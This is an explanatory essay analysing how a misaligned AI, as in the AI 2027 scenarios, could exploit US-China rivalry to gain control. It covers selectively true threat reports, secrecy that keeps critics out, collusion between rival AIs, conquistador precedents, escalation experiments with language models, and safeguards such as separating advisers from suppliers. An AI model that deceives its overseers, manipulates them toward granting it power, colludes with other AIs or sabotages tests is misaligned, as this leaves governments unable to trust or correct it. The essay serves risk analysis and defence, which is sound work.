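This works only if officials can't check the warning in time and have nobody else to turn to for weapons. The AI also needs a good record, and most of Agent-5's advice has been excellent. Without lying, the AI could describe real Chinese projects, put the worst interpretation on each and leave out any signs of restraint. Such a report would be harder to expose than a false one because every statement in it would be true. In AI 2027, a few people notice that Agent-5 seems to play down arguments for actions that would harm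 its interests, but others dismiss this as circumstantial.

The best evidence would come from comparing many of the AI's reports. An honest adviser overestimates some threats and underestimates others, and sometimes recommends a remedy that gives it no extra power, such as negotiation. If an AI's mistakes nearly all make the enemy look stronger, and its remedies nearly all give it more to control, officials should be suspicious. To spot this pattern, they would have to record the AI's forecasts and check them against evidence it hadn't supplied. With only a few months between the warning and the decision, there might be too few forecasts to judge.

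### Keeping critics out

Rivalry already gives a government a respectable reason for secrecy. A misaligned AI could therefore limit how many people see the evidence against it by recommending tighter security, without having to demand that anyone silence its critics.

Secrecy may also restrict people more than the AI. In AI 2027, separate copies of Agent-5, specially trained to keep secrets, handle classified work on especially secure computers. Agent-5 has hidden loopholes in this arrangement, so those copies can pass useful secrets to the others, while officials in different departments can't compare what they know.

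By 2028 the critics can speak freely, but they have little evidence, and they aren't allowed to see the records they would need to win the argument. They argue that superintelligent AIs wrote the safety cases and that some of the assumptions look wrong. Their opponents answer that the assumptions seem fine and that nothing bad has happened.

A leak could expose the AI, as the leaked memo nearly does in 2027. Inspectors could also expose it if they had access to every department's records and the AI had no say in choosing the inspectors. They could start by asking who recommended each restriction and whether the people it excluded had been examining the AI.

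### Turning concessions into reasons

Once Washington lets AI build weapons in a special economic zone, Beijing has a reason to do the same, and its response gives Washington a reason to go further. This security dilemma arises even if everyone tells the truth, as long as each government can see the other's build-up. Dishonest advisers make it worse, as in the Richardson example.

If the two leaders compared the advice they had received, they might find that each had been told the other was preparing a first strike and that the right response was to give AI more control. They would then have good reason to doubt both advisers. But they would have to compare advice before the weapons were built, because after that each country would have something real to fear, whatever it learned about the original warning.

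An AI could also play more than two countries against each other. *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), a podcast interview, discusses how an AI might offer technology and other advantages to countries that collaborate with it. A weak country might accept first, and its neighbours would then worry about being left behind. The AI would have to be free to negotiate for itself, whereas Agent-5 can start the same process while still officially an American adviser.

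### Settling with the rival's AI

A private settlement between the two countries' AIs is possible only if both are misaligned. They also need a way to communicate that people can't understand, and each needs some reason to believe the other will keep its word. An aligned AI would report such an offer to its government, which is why DeepCent-2 makes its offer deniable in the slowdown ending.

A settlement between the two AIs might leave very little evidence. People could check whether both AIs were recommending the same treaty terms or hardware, but two honest, competent advisers might do that too. For each AI, the greatest risk of exposure would be the other AI revealing the bargain.

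### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Five years before AI 2027, Kokotajlo wrote about how a small power could exploit local rivalries. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020), he discussed three conquerors who gained control of large territories within a few years. He argued that an AI would not have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over.

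Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. Most of the army that captured it, perhaps 98%, came from Tlaxcala and other local states that hated or feared the Aztecs. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa with 168 men, just as Atahualpa was winning a civil war against his half-brother. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. A local privateer, Timoji, helped him take Goa.

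Cortés didn't need to be stronger than the Aztecs and the Tlaxcalans together, because the Tlaxcalans wanted his help against the Aztecs. Similarly, an AI might not need to be stronger than America and China if each saw it as the best weapon against the other. Kokotajlo warned that he wasn't a historian and that the cases proved nothing about AI. He said in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that reading some histories hadn't changed his overall opinion.

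The most common objection to the comparison with the conquistadors is that disease helped them win. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including the emperor. Defenders of the comparison correctly reply that disease did not help Afonso, but he captured ports, which is much easier than conquering an empire. Disease and rivalry could also have worked together. *predictions questions about conquistadors*, a list of forecasts by someone about to read the histories, predicted that disease had helped Pizarro mainly by reducing the number of native troops and starting the Inca civil war.

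Another commenter pointed out that conquerors have to leave troops behind to hold what they take. The three conquerors solved this problem by recruiting local people, often very soon after defeating them. A misaligned AI could instead use robots, but only after people had built the factories.

Historians raise the more serious objection that the traditional story gives the Spaniards too much credit. Matthew Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that it neglects the native allies and makes the conquest look far quicker and more complete than it was. The Spanish sources are also self-serving, and much of the evidence for Cortés's brilliance comes from Cortés and his companions. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that the Spanish sources present the conquest as a just war and make the native people seem childlike.

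The Tlaxcalans could reasonably have thought that they were using Cortés. They destroyed their enemy, and their descendants kept special privileges under Spanish rule for generations. American officials in AI 2027 likewise believe that they are using Agent-5. But the Tlaxcalans knew almost nothing about Spain, whereas American officials have heard warnings about AI for years. Cortés could also expect more ships and soldiers from Spain and its colonies, while Agent-5 has to get its reinforcements from the people it is deceiving.

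### A takeover that uses war

Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, gives rivalry a different role in his story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025). A company trains an AI called U3, which soon automates its research. Some people worry that they can't understand U3's thoughts, but the company ignores their concerns because of competition between companies and between countries. U3 then secretly gains control of the company's computers. Up to this point, rivalry plays much the same role as in AI 2027 before the vote on Agent-4.

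The stories diverge later. U3 uses false intelligence to help start a war between America and China, weakening the two governments most able to resist it. It then attacks humanity with biological weapons. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 prefer an arms race that ends in peace.

War is more useful to an AI that already has its own computers and factories than to Agent-5, which needs both countries to keep building. A war could destroy the chip plants and power stations that keep Agent-5 running. An AI in its position would therefore have reason to encourage military spending while calming any crisis that might lead to fighting. Officials would probably find such an adviser reassuring, because it would seem tough but responsible.

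### Experiments on AI military advice

Real language models have run fictional countries in several experiments. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put eight copies of a model in charge of one country each for 14 simulated days. Each day the copies chose from 27 actions, which the researchers scored from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each. All five models escalated at first, even when the scenario began peacefully, and kept building up their armed forces.

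In the peaceful scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 never used nuclear weapons in any scenario, but about 7% of the actions taken by a version without safety training were nuclear attacks. These models are now very old, and the study is mainly useful as the starting point for later studies.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Asking it to consider de-escalation before acting reduced its average escalation score by 57%, and making its answers less random reduced the score by 48%. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature. But they tested only one model and didn't measure whether the countries it played achieved their goals. Asking a model to consider de-escalation also suits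 careless advice better than dishonest advice, because an AI with its own plan could write thoughtfully about de-escalation and still follow that plan.

#### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose its actual action, which could differ from the announced one.

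At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. Nuclear moves led the opponent to de-escalate only 25% of the time. The models usually did what they had announced, but Claude was more reliable at low levels of conflict than at high ones, where it often went further than it had said.

Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with a deadline. Its median peak on the escalation scale, where 1,000 means all-out nuclear war, rose from 175 to 900. It reached 1,000 twice, both times because a random accident in the game pushed it beyond the action it had chosen. If human officials respond similarly to time pressure, an AI could influence them just by warning that enemy weapons would be ready within months.

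The game's rules probably explain some of this aggression, because territory went to the side that escalated further. The games with deadlines also used different crises, so the deadline may not have caused the whole change. And 21 games are too few to give precise rates.

#### Models as advisers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on a more realistic job, recommending what a country should do in 151 situations written by experts. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In crises, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

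The models gave the same advice all five times on only 43% of the crisis questions. Three of the eight models recommended nuclear threats or attacks significantly more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points, when the questions added that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. No human experts answered the same questions, so the study can't show whether the models were more aggressive than people.

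An AI adviser may also give unusually peaceful answers when officials test it. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. It fell to 7.3 when the prompt included one more sentence saying this was a test of their alignment with human values, and every model became less willing. The chance of success had the most influence on 17 models' answers without the extra sentence, but civilian deaths had the most influence on 12 models' answers with it.

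Escalating in a game is different from deliberately deceiving one's own side. The models in Payne's games misled their opponents, which good human players might also do, and they had no government above them to deceive. Chupilkin says that his results don't establish deception by any model. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes somewhat closer evidence from simulations with 12 models, in which models deceived people without being told to and launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. But disobeying an order during a simulated crisis is very different from misinforming a government for months to gain control of its factories.

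These experiments are better evidence for the spiral of concessions, which doesn't require a dishonest AI. Two governments could frighten each other by following sincere but aggressive advice.

### Would the AIs keep their bargain?

The agreement between Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 is probably the weakest part of AI 2027's account of how AI exploits the rivalry. The two AIs have different goals, each could eventually take resources from the other, and both are skilled liars.

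The two AIs would still have something to gain from a deal. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the observation that war is costly, so there should usually be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. The same applies to two AIs, since a war between them could destroy the computers they run on and give people a chance to shut both down. They also have a lot to divide. An AI that could get half the resources in space might prefer that to a gamble on getting everything, especially if it valued the first half more than the second.

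#### Reasons to break it

Two of Fearon's explanations for why rivals fight instead of settling are that each side has reasons to misrepresent its strength, and that neither can always commit itself to keeping an agreement. The second problem is especially serious when one side expects to become stronger. Agent-5 is ahead in the race ending, so it may do better by waiting. If DeepCent-2 expects that, it has a reason to act before the gap grows.

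AI 2027's solution is Consensus-1, but each AI must be sure that the other hasn't designed it to be secretly loyal to itself. Agent-4 hid such a loyalty from its human overseers when it built Agent-5, and a stronger AI might be able to do the same to a weaker one. The AI Futures Project argues that anyone who can align a superintelligence to a list of rules can also align it to a treaty, but they would still have to prove to a suspicious partner that they had done so. There is also no one to enforce the bargain until Consensus-1 takes over.

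The conquistadors offer precedents for both outcomes. Spain and Portugal agreed in 1494 to divide the lands outside Europe between them, and the agreement held fairly well. Individual conquerors cooperated much less. Cortés had to fight a rival Spanish expedition in 1520, before he had defeated the Aztecs. Pizarro's side executed his former partner, Diego de Almagro, in 1538, and Almagro's supporters murdered Pizarro three years later. These quarrels didn't save the Aztecs or the Incas. The emperor Moctezuma exchanged messages with the rival expedition's leader, but Cortés defeated the expedition and recruited most of its men.

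#### Why one AI might expose the other

Rivalry gives each AI a reason to report the other. If Agent-5 could convince Beijing that DeepCent-2 was disloyal, the Chinese government might shut down Agent-5's only serious competitor. That would give America a huge advantage, and Washington would probably trust Agent-5 more.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a bargain gives the two AIs a 90% chance of taking over together and splitting everything equally, so each can expect 45% of the total. If one reports the other instead, it has an 80% chance of getting everything if the rival government believes it, and a 20% chance if not. Reporting is the better choice only if the chance of being believed is above about 42%. Reporting could also lead people to ask whether the informer was misaligned too. If that reduced the 80% to 60%, the chance of being believed would have to exceed about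 63%.

The slowdown ending suggests that one power could have very little chance of convincing the other that its AI is misaligned. Safer-4, the American AI, strongly suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned. American diplomats tell the Chinese and offer to prove it if they can examine the model, but the Chinese suspect a trick and refuse. The Americans then supply tests for the Chinese to run themselves. Older Chinese models build and run them, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that it sabotaged the tests, since it has been running security at the datacenters, but this doesn't persuade the Chinese. Lie detectors don't help either, because each government would distrust the other's devices and DeepCent-2 could have tampered with China's.

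Rivalry makes it more tempting to expose the other AI, but also makes the accusation harder to believe. A government may also prefer to keep quiet, as the White House does about DeepCent-2's offer to betray China.

A bargain between the two AIs seems most plausible if they are about equally strong and fear people more than each other, and if their countries wouldn't believe a warning. It is less plausible in the race ending, where Agent-5 has a growing lead. But the handover doesn't require a bargain, because each AI could frighten its own government into giving it factories without contacting the other. If the AIs later fought instead of making peace, people would be caught between two robot armies and might not be able to control the winner.

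### Safeguards

#### Separating the adviser from the supplier

The AI that assesses Chinese weapons shouldn't also design, build or command the American response, because it could then gain from writing a frightening report. A government could use models from different companies for these jobs and ask people to investigate when the models disagree.

This separation wouldn't help much if the models shared a flaw or cooperated secretly. Two copies of Agent-5 under different names would offer no protection, and models trained by similar methods might have similar aims. The separation would also slow down the people building weapons, who would have to wait for someone else's assessment, but a single delay of a few weeks would do little harm.

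#### Independent human intelligence

Satellite photographs eventually corrected the mistaken American belief in a missile gap with the Soviet Union, but digital images would be less reliable if the AI under suspicion had processed them. A government would need some sources that never passed through that AI, such as human agents, inspectors, or cameras whose recordings went directly to analysts. It would also need analysts who could still interpret the evidence without AI.

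Insect-sized drones don't show up in satellite photographs, and human analysts couldn't verify every claim about a new design. But large programmes use electricity, metal and transport, which are harder to hide. If Agent-5 reported a vast Chinese build-up and the analysts found no sign of the materials it would need, the President would have a reason to wait.

#### Direct contact between the rivals

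America and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after messages between their leaders took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. America and China would need a similar channel that AI couldn't edit or interpret. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the two delegations meet in person, but the Americans listen to Safer-4 through earpieces and the Chinese consult DeepCent-2 on laptops, so the AIs are effectively running the negotiations.

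Leaders could use the channel to compare warnings, although each side would have to reveal something about its intelligence and would wonder whether the other was lying. They could also agree in advance how to investigate a claim that one country's AI was disloyal. The tests would have to run on computers that the accused AI had never managed, and the AI shouldn't be able to recognise them as tests, given how much a single sentence changed the answers in Chupilkin's experiment.

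Such an agreement has a small precedent. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear states as having made some form of that commitment. A similar promise about who may assess threats would be harder to check. But if the promise made a warning about a disloyal AI more believable, one AI would also gain more by betraying the other.
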